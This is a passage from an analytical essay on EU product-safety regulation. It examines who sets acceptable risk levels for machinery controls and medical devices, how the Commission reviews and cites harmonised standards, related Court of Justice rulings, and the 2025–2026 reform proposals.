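None of this shows that a product is safe enough. An engineer can find out what the best saws do, or what most saw makers do, by examining saws. But whether the remaining injuries are acceptable depends on what people gain from the saw, who gets hurt and what it would cost to avoid the harm. Guide 2, the standards bodies' own vocabulary, defines the state of the art without mentioning risk and defines safety separately, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.

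The state of the art can be less safe than it should be, or safer than it needs to be. If every product in an industry is dangerous, because nobody has found a better design or had much reason to look for one, a product that matches the state of the art is dangerous too. If products are already safe enough, the minimum still keeps rising, and customers pay for improvements they might not have chosen. The Commission's cost test deals fairly well with the second problem, because a large expense to prevent a trivial injury is not reasonable, but it deals with the first only where a better solution already exists.

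The gap appears in the Machinery Directive's order of steps. A manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible by design, then protect people against those that remain, and finally inform users of any risk left. Like the toy rule on sharp edges, "as far as possible" sets no clear limit. It also sets no level of remaining risk above which nobody should sell the machine, even with a warning.

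The best answer to this objection is that the law never relies on the state of the art alone. As the European Commission points out in its machinery guide, the EU treaty requires harmonising measures to take a high level of protection as their base. Member states must also allow machinery on the market only if it satisfies the directive and "does not endanger the health and safety of persons" when people install, maintain and use it properly. The Medical Device Regulation goes further. It explicitly requires acceptable risk and a high level of protection, and mentions the state of the art only as something to take into account. On this view, current practice is evidence about what a manufacturer can do, and a separate duty determines whether that is enough.

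German law contains a similar but more structured idea. The legal scholar Marburger (1981) explained that as the possible harm increases, the law requires more effort to prevent it and lets authorities treat it as a danger at a lower probability. In exceptional cases, a remote possibility is enough. The German Federal Constitutional Court applied the same reasoning to reactors, holding that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still as the consequences become more serious. Neither rule depends on what other operators do.

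The answer works in legal principle, because an authority that bans a dangerous machine can rely on the separate duty even if every competitor's machine is just as bad. But the duty is hard to apply. The treaty provision binds the EU institutions that make the law and contains nothing an inspector can measure. "Does not endanger" cannot mean the absence of all risk, since no saw could meet that test, so someone has to decide how much risk is too much. And an assessor deciding whether protection is "high" will naturally compare the product with others on the market, and so fall back on the state of the art.

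The Constitutional Court did not put a number on acceptable risk either. The Atomic Energy Act did not tolerate residual damage, but authorities could license a plant without being absolutely certain that it would cause no future damage. Parliament did not have to define the remaining risk precisely. The Court left its kind and extent to the executive, which was better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing the evidence. Judges were not to substitute their own view, because no legal criteria existed for such a decision. If later developments cast doubt on the original policy, the constitution could oblige parliament to reconsider it.

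The Court did, however, identify who was responsible. Parliament decided to allow the technology, and before each reactor was built, a public authority decided whether the remaining risk was low enough. Most products under the New Approach reach the market without a public authority making that decision. The manufacturer evaluates the risk itself, and if it follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that the product satisfies the law. Users then bear the level of risk that the standards committee was willing to accept, unless an authority later challenges it.

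## Machinery and medical devices: who decided how much risk was acceptable

The Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to build control systems that prevent hazardous situations. But any component can fail, and the directive does not state how rare failures must be for a machine to comply. The laws on medical devices require risks to be acceptable but do not set an acceptable level. Manufacturers in both sectors have worked under New Approach laws since the 1990s, long enough to see who set these levels instead.

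### A failure rate for machine controls

A standards committee decided how much risk was acceptable for machinery when it wrote EN ISO 13849-1. The standard covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a blade when someone opens the guard door. In *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues explain how designers use the standard. All of them work at the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose experts helped to write it.

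The designer assesses each hazard as if the safety function meant to control it were absent. The designer first asks whether an injury would normally heal, or would be permanent or fatal. The designer then asks whether people are exposed often (more than once every 15 minutes) or for long (more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time), and whether someone who notices the danger could still get out of the way.

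Each question has two possible answers. A decision tree called the risk graph assigns each of the eight combinations one of five required performance levels, from a, the least demanding, to e. If the injury would be permanent, exposure is rare and escape is hardly possible, the required level is d. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column of the table applies these ranges to 10,000 machines that each run for 4,000 hours a year and have one safety function.

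| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures a year in 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 400 to 4,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 120 to 400 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 to 120 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 40 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 to 4 |

The 10,000 machines run for a combined 40 million hours a year. At level d, with 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, that gives 4 to 40 failures. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard in full and still expect the safety function to fail on up to 40 machines every year.

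A failed door switch, for example, injures someone only if they open the door while the blade is moving, reach in and cannot pull back in time. Injuries should therefore be much rarer than these failures, although a failure that nobody notices leaves workers unprotected until someone repairs it. The standard does not convert its failure rates into injury rates.

Nobody can measure such rates on a single machine, because level d allows one failure in 250 to 2,500 years of use. Designers calculate them from the reliability of the components, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that its self-tests detect. They also have to show that one cause, such as overheating, will not disable both channels of a redundant system. To do this, they score eight typical countermeasures and need at least 65 points out of 100, a pass mark the committee also chose. The calculation excludes software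 errors and other design faults, for which the standard prescribes precautions that become stricter as the level rises.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the safety function. Suppose that opening a door stops five drives. If the designer counts all five, their failure rates add up and may exceed the range for the required level. Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only the drives that endanger a person at that door. If there are only two, the same machine may pass. This is sensible, since the other three drives cannot hurt anyone there. But the limit in the table then applies to each function and not to the whole machine, so a machine with several safety functions may fail more often than that limit.

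The legislators chose none of these figures. An earlier standard, EN 954-1 of 1996, classified control systems without using failure rates. Its successor introduced them, but the law contained none before or after the change. Designers can instead use IEC 62061, a standard for electrical and electronic controls with a similar scale, but 90% of the 715 people surveyed by the international standards bodies in 2012 and 2013 used EN ISO 13849-1. ISO (2023) kept the performance levels in the current edition, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) offers a more precise way to calculate the failure rates.

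### Choosing the level for a particular machine

The risk graph is in an informative annex, so a designer may use another method to find the required level. Many types of machine have their own standard, written by a separate committee, which often specifies the level so that the designer doesn't have to choose it.

Hauke and colleagues use a paper-cutting guillotine as an example. The operator places a stack of paper under the knife by hand, a clamping bar presses it flat, and the knife comes down. The knife could amputate a limb, the operator continually reaches into the danger zone, and the knife falls too fast to avoid. These three answers lead to level e, the top of the scale. The safety functions include a control that keeps both of the operator's hands out of the danger zone during the cut and a light curtain that stops the cut if another person reaches in.

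They then compare the result with guillotines already in use, which have level e and few accidents. The standard allows a designer to go down one level if a hazardous event is improbable, and a good accident record on comparable machines can be evidence of this. But the designer may not go below the level those machines have. A good record at level e does not show that level d would be enough, because nobody can predict how many more accidents a lower level would cause. If the existing guillotines had the same record at level d, the designer could rely on it to choose d, even though the committee's risk graph gives e.

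The risk graph contains value judgements as well as engineering. It treats a lost finger and a death alike, and it does not account for how many people a single failure could harm. The number of people hardly matters for most machines, which injure one or two at a time. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a stricter top level called SIL 4, but according to Hauke and colleagues, risks large enough to require it are unknown in machinery.

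### A process without a threshold for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, prescribes a process rather than a scale of this kind. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, compares each risk with criteria it has set in advance, reduces the risks that fail to meet them, and monitors the device in use. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) records that the 2007 edition explicitly left the decision about acceptable risk "to the manufacturer". ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition, requires objective criteria but still sets no levels of acceptable risk.

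For example, the maker of an infusion pump might accept a fault that causes brief discomfort to one patient in 1,000, but accept a potentially fatal fault only if it affects fewer than one in a million. A competitor could choose looser figures and still comply with the standard.

Leaving the figures out makes sense because no single failure rate could suit every medical device. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that there are two million kinds of device on the world market. They range from sticking plasters to heart valves. A risk of death that would be unacceptable for a plaster may be well worth taking for a valve that keeps the patient alive.

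But the legislators gave manufacturers little help in deciding how much risk was acceptable. The device directives of the 1990s required that risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits and that manufacturers reduce them "as far as possible". *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the directives' risk requirements as general and not very specific.

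### The dispute over the 2012 edition

In October 2010 a routine international review confirmed ISO 14971 by a broad majority. A month later the European Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards for medical devices, including the European edition of ISO 14971, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). These standards were then compared in depth with the directives.

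In July 2012 CEN published the standard as EN ISO 14971:2012, with its rules unchanged but its Annexes Z revised. An Annex Z lists which clauses of a standard correspond to which requirements of an EU law. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, CEN and CENELEC introduced these annexes in 1994 after long discussions with the Commission and the member states. A manufacturer can claim the presumption of conformity only for requirements that the annex lists as covered. CEN could therefore narrow the standard's legal effect in Europe without changing the text that manufacturers used elsewhere.

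The annexes named seven "content deviations", points on which the standard departed from the directives or might appear to.

| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | European annexes of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | The manufacturer must reduce every risk and weigh it against the benefit |
| Threshold for acceptable risk | The manufacturer chooses it | The manufacturer may not apply one before reducing all risks and weighing them against the benefit |
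| Cost | The manufacturer may stop when a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" | The manufacturer must reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the cost |
| Weighing risk against benefit | Not necessary for every risk | Necessary for each risk and for all risks together |
| Protective measures | The manufacturer may stop once a risk is acceptable | The manufacturer must go on unless further measures add no safety |
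| Safe design | The standard leaves the term undefined | Both design and construction must be inherently safe |
| Warnings and instructions | They count as reducing the risk | They do not count |

The rows on thresholds and cost caused the most difficulty. Suppose a new coating would prevent one infection in every million implants but double the price. A manufacturer reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" could decide that the coating costs too much for the safety it adds. The annexes required the manufacturer to use it, and to keep looking for ways to reduce risks it had previously considered too small to matter.

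Manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities read the annexes differently, so the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group issued a common interpretation in October 2014. The group argued that "as far as possible", read strictly, gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and could make devices unaffordable for many patients. It also cited the preamble to the 1993 directive, where the legislators had written that references to reducing risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection".

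The argument was strong because the annexes had ruled out a consideration that the legislators had expressly mentioned in the preamble. A preamble cannot override a binding requirement, but it can clarify an ambiguous one. The preamble sentence that mentioned this consideration also limited the argument, because cost could not justify anything less than a high level of protection.

The group's practical advice, which went further than its legal argument, was that manufacturers should treat a risk as acceptable if it was unlikely to cause death or a serious deterioration in health. They should reduce any other risk to a recorded end point, preferably taken from a harmonised standard, then from another recognised standard, and failing that from the state of the art and best medical practice. This largely restored the threshold that the annexes had prohibited. The group wrote that manufacturers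 must not trade safety against business interests, but it also let them define when to stop reducing a risk.

Of the 18 people in the working group, 12 came from manufacturers or their trade associations and six came from notified bodies, which manufacturers pay. According to the paper, the Commission had not accepted it. Manufacturers therefore had to choose between annexes that reflected the Commission's view and a paper from some of the organisations that certified their devices. The legislators had not changed the text of the essential requirements in the meantime.

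### The legislators' answer and the 2019 edition

Parliament and the Council settled part of the dispute when they replaced the medical device directives with the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Under Annex I, reducing risks as far as possible means reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

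This gives manufacturers a point at which they can stop reducing risk. The maker of an X-ray scanner can always lower the radiation dose further, but below some dose the images become too poor to show a tumour. The patient then loses more from the worse diagnosis than they gain from the lower dose, so the manufacturer does not have to lower it that far.

The definition does not mention cost. A manufacturer that leaves out the expensive coating would presumably have to argue that the higher price harms patients, for instance because fewer of them could get the implant. It is doubtful whether that argument belongs in a ratio about the benefits and risks of using the device. The legislators were also inconsistent. CEN's *Medical devices* (2021) shows that at least one requirement in their regulation on diagnostic tests, adopted on the same day, uses the words "as low as reasonably practicable".

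The legislators resolved the point about warnings more clearly. Under the 2017 regulation, warnings and training are the last way to reduce risk, after safe design and protective measures, and telling users about the remaining risk is a separate duty. The 2014 working group had drawn almost the same distinction.

But they still don't set a level of acceptable risk. The manufacturer must manage risks so that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged acceptable". Because the manufacturer must manage the risks, it makes this judgement first, and a notified body reviews it for higher-risk devices. The manufacturer must also reconsider its judgement as evidence comes in from devices on the market.

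The regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose, whose risks cannot be offset by a benefit to a patient's health. These products may present no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. The legislators gave no figure for this maximum and left the Commission to adopt common specifications on risk management for such products.

ISO published its new edition of the standard two years later. StarFish Medical's *ALARP to AFAP, the MDR and ISO 14971:2019+A11:2021* points out that a note in this edition still lists "as low as reasonably practicable" among the approaches a manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk can take. The standard therefore permits an approach that the European annexes ruled out in 2012.

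CEN dealt with this in December 2021 by adding new annexes to the European edition. They require the manufacturer to ensure that its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the regulation, but they contain no list of deviations. BSI's *Further amendment to lists of harmonised standards* reports that the Commission cited the amended standard in May 2022. By then the regulation had applied for almost a year.

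The presumption of conformity is also narrower than the standard's title suggests. For most of the requirements it addresses, the annex covers only the process, not how the manufacturer carries it out for a particular device. The annex's table omits both the definition of "as far as possible" and the regulation's first requirement, that devices be safe and effective and their risks acceptable when weighed against the benefits. A later requirement repeats this weighing, but the annex covers it only as a process. A manufacturer that follows the standard can therefore presume that its risk management process is sound, but not that its device is safe enough.

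The old disagreement about small risks also remains. *Risk Management for MDR*, by NAMSA, a consultancy for device makers, notes that ISO's guidance lets a manufacturer leave negligible risks as they are, whereas the regulation requires it to reduce them. CEN set out such conflicts one by one in 2012, but each manufacturer now has to find and resolve them itself.

Cost is a political question again. In its 2025 proposal to simplify the regulation, the European Commission wrote that several requirements were out of proportion to the devices' risks, and that the burden could lead manufacturers to stop supplying some devices. The Commission objected mainly to certification and administrative burdens, not to the duty to reduce risk, but its objections support the working group's point from 2014 that a rule meant to protect patients can also deprive them of a device.

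### What keeps these decisions in check

A committee set the failure rates for machine controls, and each medical device maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The legislators intervened only for medical devices, more than six years after the Commission's objection, and they set a rule for when to stop reducing risk rather than an acceptable level of risk. They did not decide how much risk was acceptable in either sector, although the simple account of the New Approach suggests that legislators do this and leave only the technical means to others.

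A defender of the system can reply that who decides matters less than whether anyone notices and corrects a bad decision. In machinery, accident records make this possible. If guillotines at level e still cut off fingers, insurers and inspectors will find out, and the committee can raise its requirements. The German accident insurers have a direct interest in raising them because they pay for the injuries, and their experts help write the standard.

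A single manufacturer can learn much less from its own records. A firm with 200 machines in use at level d should expect between 0.08 and 0.8 dangerous failures a year, and even fewer injuries. It could go for years without an accident even if its controls were several times worse than the standard allows. Only someone who collects reports from many firms can tell whether controls meet the standard, so this check depends more on insurers and public authorities than on the market.

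Medical devices have another check on risk, because the patient who bears the risk of a heart valve also benefits from it. Patients and their doctors can refuse a device that does not seem worth the risk. A manufacturer that tolerates too much risk also has to defend its decision to a notified body, which can compare the device with existing treatments. This check works less well for machines, because the worker at the guillotine bears the risk while much of the benefit goes to the employer and the customers.

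Long practice helps committees in both sectors, because they can start from risk levels that have already proved tolerable and change them in small steps. Device makers have had European risk management standards since 1994, and Hauke and colleagues draw on 35 years of testing machine controls at their institute.

The New Approach worked well on the whole up to the early 2000s. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it had ensured a high level of protection for safety and health across a wide range of products. Standards bodies had received mandates for more than 3,500 standards, and fewer than five of those they published had not been fully or partially accepted as harmonised standards. This shows that governments seldom objected, but not that the chosen levels of risk were right.

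The agency also found that most disputes over long-term harm to health and the environment were about two of the 26 product areas, toys and packaging. In toys, the main concern was hazardous chemicals, which children absorbed in small amounts. It was difficult to trace any later harm to a particular toy. Governments could not tell from accident records whether the permitted level was too high, so they had to argue about it from incomplete data.

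## Commission review and court rulings since 2008

A failure rate or test cylinder chosen by a standards committee gains legal force only when the Commission cites the standard that contains it. Public control over acceptable risk therefore depends on what the Commission checks before citation and what the courts can check afterwards. Both checks have become stricter since 2008.

### The 2008 framework

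Parliament and the Council renewed the New Approach in 2008 with two main laws. Regulation 765/2008 required each member state to name a single accreditation body, which checks that laboratories and notified bodies are competent. It also set general rules on CE marking and market surveillance. Decision 768/2008 is a template for product laws, with model articles on the duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors, on notified bodies and on the presumption of conformity. It also offers a choice of conformity assessment procedures called modules. The toy maker uses Module A when it checks its own duck, and would need Module B, the EU-type examination, for a very small wheel.

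The template does not bind manufacturers directly. It takes effect when legislators copy its articles into a law on toys, lifts or machinery.

Four years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) set out the rules on how standards are made, covering every stage from the Commission's request to the withdrawal of a citation.

### From request to citation

The Commission announces the standards it wants in an annual work programme, except in urgent cases. It then drafts a standardisation request, which sets a deadline and requirements for the content. It must consult the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, and environmental and social interests. A committee of member state officials votes on the draft request and can block it by qualified majority. The standards body then has one month to accept or refuse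 the request.

The request is a public authority's best chance to influence how much risk is acceptable, because the Commission can use it to ask for a particular level of protection before drafting starts. But the Commission would then be making a choice that the legislators left open.

A technical committee of the standards body writes the text by consensus. The standards bodies must "encourage and facilitate" participation by small firms and by consumer, environmental and social groups, but the regulation gives these groups no vote. The Commission has some financial leverage, because it normally pays drafting grants as lump sums on condition that the standards body delivers on time and that these groups are properly represented. Member states must encourage their market surveillance authorities to join national work on requested standards, but only "where appropriate".

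In 2022 the legislators added a rule that only representatives of national standards bodies may accept a request, approve the new work it needs or adopt the resulting standard. This mattered most for ETSI, whose members include companies from outside Europe. Many national standards bodies, including Germany's DIN, are private organisations, so the rule did not make these decisions governmental.

While a harmonised standard is being prepared, national bodies may not publish conflicting standards, and afterwards they must withdraw any they already have. The level of protection the committee sets therefore replaces the levels in earlier national standards.

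The Commission and the standards bodies must together assess whether the document meets the request. For much of this work, the Commission relies on outside experts called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants. They compare drafts with the request and the law, usually when the draft goes out for public comment and again before the final vote. They check, for example, whether a clause covers the legal requirement the annex links it to. If they find a fault, the committee normally has to revise the draft or risk the Commission not citing the standard.

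The Commission must cite a harmonised standard "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. Otherwise, the Commission can limit or refuse the citation.

| Commission's decision | Effect for a manufacturer that follows the standard |
|---|---|
| Cite in full | Presumption of conformity for every requirement the standard covers |
| Cite with a restriction | Presumption of conformity, except on the points the Commission excludes |
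| Refuse to cite | No presumption, though the manufacturer may still use the standard as technical evidence |
| Restrict or withdraw an existing citation | The presumption becomes narrower or ends |

In January 2015, the Commission cited the 2013 amended version of EN 474-1, a standard on earth-moving machinery, with a restriction that excluded the clause on the operator's field of view. A maker of diggers could rely on the standard for other hazards but had to show separately that the operator could see people near the machine.

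A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, before or after its citation, if it considers that the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. It must explain its reasons in detail. The Commission then consults the national officials responsible for that law, or other experts, and decides on the objection. Member states can only advise on whether to cite a new standard, but a qualified majority of them can block a decision to keep, restrict or withdraw an existing citation. Companies, trade unions and consumer groups have no right to object formally, so they have to persuade a government or Parliament to do so.

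These powers allow the Commission to block a weak standard but not to write a better one, and their effectiveness depends on how much the law specifies. A consultant can check that EN ISO 13849-1 addresses the duty to build control systems that prevent hazardous situations. But the Machinery Directive sets no failure rate, so the consultant has no legal figure to compare with the committee's. The Commission therefore accepts the committee's figure when it cites the standard.

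### The Meroni doctrine

The Court of Justice set limits on delegation to private bodies in its June 1958 judgment in *Meroni*. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Two bodies under Belgian private law managed the scheme and calculated what each steelmaker owed to its fund. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the sum demanded from it, and the Court annulled the High Authority's decision.

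Under the doctrine lawyers draw from this case, a public authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria it has set. It may not delegate discretion wide enough for the other body to make policy, because that body's choices would then replace the authority's own, and responsibility would pass to an organisation the treaty had not given it to. The other body must also meet the conditions that would have bound the authority, such as any duty to give reasons and answer to the courts.

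The Court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014, when it upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to restrict short selling in emergencies. It accepted some discretion because the legislators had defined the power precisely and courts could review its use. But ESMA is a public body created by EU law, whereas CEN is a private association, like the scrap bodies in the 1958 case. Critics of the New Approach therefore usually start from that case's stricter rule.

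*Meroni* requires much the same thing as the precision test in the 1985 resolution. If an essential requirement is precise enough for an authority to judge a product directly, it can also serve as the objective criterion for judging a standard. If it only requires risk to be reduced as far as possible, the standards committee has to decide how much reduction is enough, which looks much more like a policy decision.

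### Private standards under the treaty: Fra.bo

The first of the modern rulings, *Fra.bo* (2012), concerned a national standard. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water and gas pipes. In 2000 it obtained a certificate from DVGW, a private association of the German gas and water industry. DVGW later revised its standard to test whether the fitting's seal could withstand water at 110 degrees Celsius for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo did not submit a successful test report, and DVGW cancelled the certificate in 2005.

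German law did not require the certificate, but it presumed that certified products met the rules for connection to the water supply. Without it, the fittings were very hard to sell in Germany. The Court held that the treaty's rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW's standard-setting and certification, because DVGW in practice controlled access to the market.

A private standards body could therefore have to justify a technical choice in court, such as the length of a test, even though no law required anyone to follow its standard. But no harmonised standard existed for these fittings, and the Court did not decide whether CEN has the same duty.

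### Harmonised standards as part of EU law: James Elliott

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the stone made it swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The contract required stone that complied with the Irish edition of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, and the parties disagreed about how to prove a breach. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the standard.

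In October 2016 the Court replied that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private organisation had written the standard, but to implement a directive and under the Commission's mandate and supervision, and publication gave it legal effects.

The Court also limited those effects. The presumption of conformity exists so that products can move freely between countries, and it did not oblige an Irish judge to find that the stone was of merchantable quality under a sales contract. In *Anstar* (2017), the Court interpreted another harmonised standard to decide whether it covered certain metal fastenings for concrete.

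The Commission now had a new reason to examine standards closely, because the Court regarded the standards it was putting into effect as law. It began to cite them through formal decisions instead of simple lists. Industry complained that finished standards were waiting too long to be cited, and in 2018 the Commission promised to clear the backlog. The reform proposals of 2025 and 2026 are partly a response to that delay.

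### Challenging a citation: Global Garden

*James Elliott* established that the Court could interpret a standard, but not how anyone could have a bad one removed. In January 2017 the EU's lower court, the General Court, partly answered that question in *Global Garden*. Latvia had banned an electric lawnmower made by Global Garden Products Italy, and the Commission had declared the ban justified under the Machinery Directive's safeguard clause. The manufacturer asked the court to annul that decision.

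The General Court treated the Commission's decisions to publish the references of harmonised standards as legal acts. An applicant can therefore challenge such a decision in an action for annulment, even if nobody can sue over the CEN committee's vote on the standard.

An applicant normally has about two months to bring such a case, and a private applicant must show that the decision concerns it directly. A manufacturer may be able to show this, but a parents' association worried about a toy standard probably could not. Governments do not have to show it. Germany considered several standards for construction products incomplete and challenged the Commission's decisions on them, but lost its final appeal in December 2020.

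### Standards that the public could not read

Legislators sometimes make a standard compulsory. EU tobacco law limits each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and it requires laboratories to measure these by ISO methods. In the ISO test, a machine draws smoke through the cigarette while the filter's tiny ventilation holes stay open. Smokers partly cover the holes with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine measures.

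Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, and several other organisations asked the Dutch authorities to have cigarettes tested the way people actually smoke them and to have those over the limits taken off the market. The ISO standards were not published in the Official Journal, and readers had to buy them.

The Court ruled in February 2022 that legislators may refer to such standards without publishing them, but that an unpublished standard cannot bind the general public. It can, however, bind manufacturers that have access to the official text through the national standards bodies. The foundation was therefore not bound by the ISO method, and the Dutch court had to decide without relying on that method whether the measurements were adequate.

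This case also shows how much a test method can determine. Parliament and the Council had put numerical limits in the law, which they seldom do for machinery or medical devices. But they left the test method to ISO, and the amount of tar a smoker could inhale from a lawful cigarette still depended on whether the machine covered the holes in the filter.

The Court considered access to harmonised standards in *Public.Resource.Org*. The American non-profit of that name and an Irish one, Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for copies of four CEN standards. Three belonged to EN 71, the toy series that includes the small-parts cylinder, and the fourth described a method used in testing for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which claim copyright in the texts and sell them. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

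The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024 and annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them to learn their rights and duties and to check whether a product complies. The Court also considered that, although the standards are voluntary, a manufacturer that departs from a cited one may face so much cost and difficulty that it has little real choice. For nickel, the law made CEN's test methods compulsory.

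The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, although its adviser, Advocate General Laila Medina, had argued that it should not. The ruling left the standards bodies with a financial problem, because they fund part of their work by selling the texts of standards. ISO and IEC, whose standards CEN and CENELEC often adopt as European ones, sued the Commission before the General Court in late 2024 over access to such standards. If the public can read an international standard free in Europe, ISO and IEC may also find it harder to sell that standard elsewhere.

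### Delegated power or unreviewable rules

These rulings sharpened a dilemma that legal scholars had discussed for years. If harmonised standards are law, private bodies may be exercising delegated power, and under *Meroni* they may not make policy. If they are not law, the courts have no basis for interpreting or reviewing them, even though the standards do much to determine what firms can sell and how much risk users bear. Hans-W. Micklitz, who had worked on the study led by Joerges, wrote with Rob van Gestel in 2013 that judicial review was breaking down the "club house" of the private standards bodies.

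In *James Elliott* the Court accepted that standards are part of the law, but it did not apply *Meroni* to them.

Defenders of the New Approach reply that the EU has delegated no lawmaking power. The 2012 regulation describes standards as voluntary at the start of its preamble and defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Only the Commission can create a presumption of conformity, which it does by citing the standard, and the courts can review that decision.

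This reply describes the legal form correctly, but a firm that rejects a cited standard can choose its technical solution much more freely than the level of risk, as the rules for toys and machinery show.

The Commission's control over citation is a better argument, because a public body that can refuse a standard has not given up responsibility for it. The strength of this argument depends on how specific the law is. The toy regulation limits power supplies to 24 volts, so the Commission can check a standard against a figure the legislators chose, which is the sort of review *Meroni* requires. For small parts or machine controls, the law sets only a general aim. The Commission can reject a standard that plainly fails to achieve that aim, but it has no criterion for choosing between two defensible levels of protection.

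Judges have the same difficulty, because a court would need a legal rule on how high a permitted failure rate is too high before it could annul a citation on that ground. EU courts also tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions and intervene only for clear errors. A court can more easily correct an unfair procedure or a refusal to disclose a text, as it did for Public.Resource.Org, than an excessive level of risk.

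Free access to a finished standard helps outsiders criticise it, but only after the committee has made its choices. A complaint to the European Ombudsman about AI standards concerns the drafting stage, including the committee's transparency and its range of experts.

### Common specifications

The Commission can avoid the problem of private delegation by writing the technical requirements itself, as common specifications. The 1998 directive on diagnostic tests provided for an early version, called common technical specifications, for high-risk products such as HIV tests. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives them more force than the toy regulation does, because a device maker must follow them unless it can justify a solution that is at least as safe. Later laws on machinery, batteries and the cybersecurity of digital products include them as a fallback that gives a presumption of conformity.

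In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend and align these powers in a package known as Omnibus IV. A regulation would amend the laws on cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, machinery, batteries and ecodesign, and a directive would make similar changes to other product laws. The package would also digitise paperwork such as declarations and instructions.

Industry associations expressed "serious reservations" in their *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications*. They supported faster standardisation but feared that the Commission would build a parallel structure and weaken its partnership with the standards bodies. These associations represent the companies that contribute most to writing standards, so they would lose influence if the Commission wrote more of the rules. Their point about expertise still holds, however, because the Commission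 would need engineers who know the products.

Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, raised objections that do not depend on industry's position. The Commission must consult and obtain approval before it requests a harmonised standard, but the agency's *Common Specifications* found it unclear whether similar safeguards would apply when the Commission wrote its own specifications. The agency also asked who would take part in the drafting and how the results would fit with international standards, which World Trade Organization rules require states to use as a basis for technical regulations. Copyright was another complication. Kommerskollegium recommended using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer rules on transparency and participation.

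These objections concern legitimacy as well as efficiency. Common specifications do not raise the *Meroni* problem of private power, because the Commission, a public body, writes them. But the Commission is not the legislature, and its texts can contain decisions about acceptable risk just as a standards committee's can. If Parliament and the Council have not set the level of acceptable risk, common specifications only move that decision from the committee to the Commission.

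By March 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had each prepared amendments to the European Commission's text. In its summary for the law on hazardous substances in electrical equipment, Parliament describes common specifications as "a last resort" for urgent concerns that other measures cannot adequately address. If Parliament thinks a specification does not meet the essential requirements, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission must assess the explanation but decides for itself whether to amend the specification. In its summary of the parallel regulation, Parliament adds that the power to adopt common specifications should last only until the revised standardisation law enters into force.

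The negotiators had reached a provisional agreement by late May 2026, as the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records. The version the Council then sent to Parliament no longer included the European Commission's planned amendment to Regulation 765/2008. Because common specifications had a time limit, the longer-term rules would depend on the next reform.

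### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission expects its proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new Standardisation Regulation to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

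The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and let interim documents support a claim of conformity while the full standard is being prepared. Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback measure". The Commission could make more use, under defined conditions, of technical specifications written outside the European system, and could bring in other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised work. The plan also includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Adach, who welcomes the proposal on behalf of the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, expects open source communities to benefit.

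The Commission would write the Court's recent rulings on access into law by creating repositories where anyone can read standards developed under EU law for free. It would also strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part.

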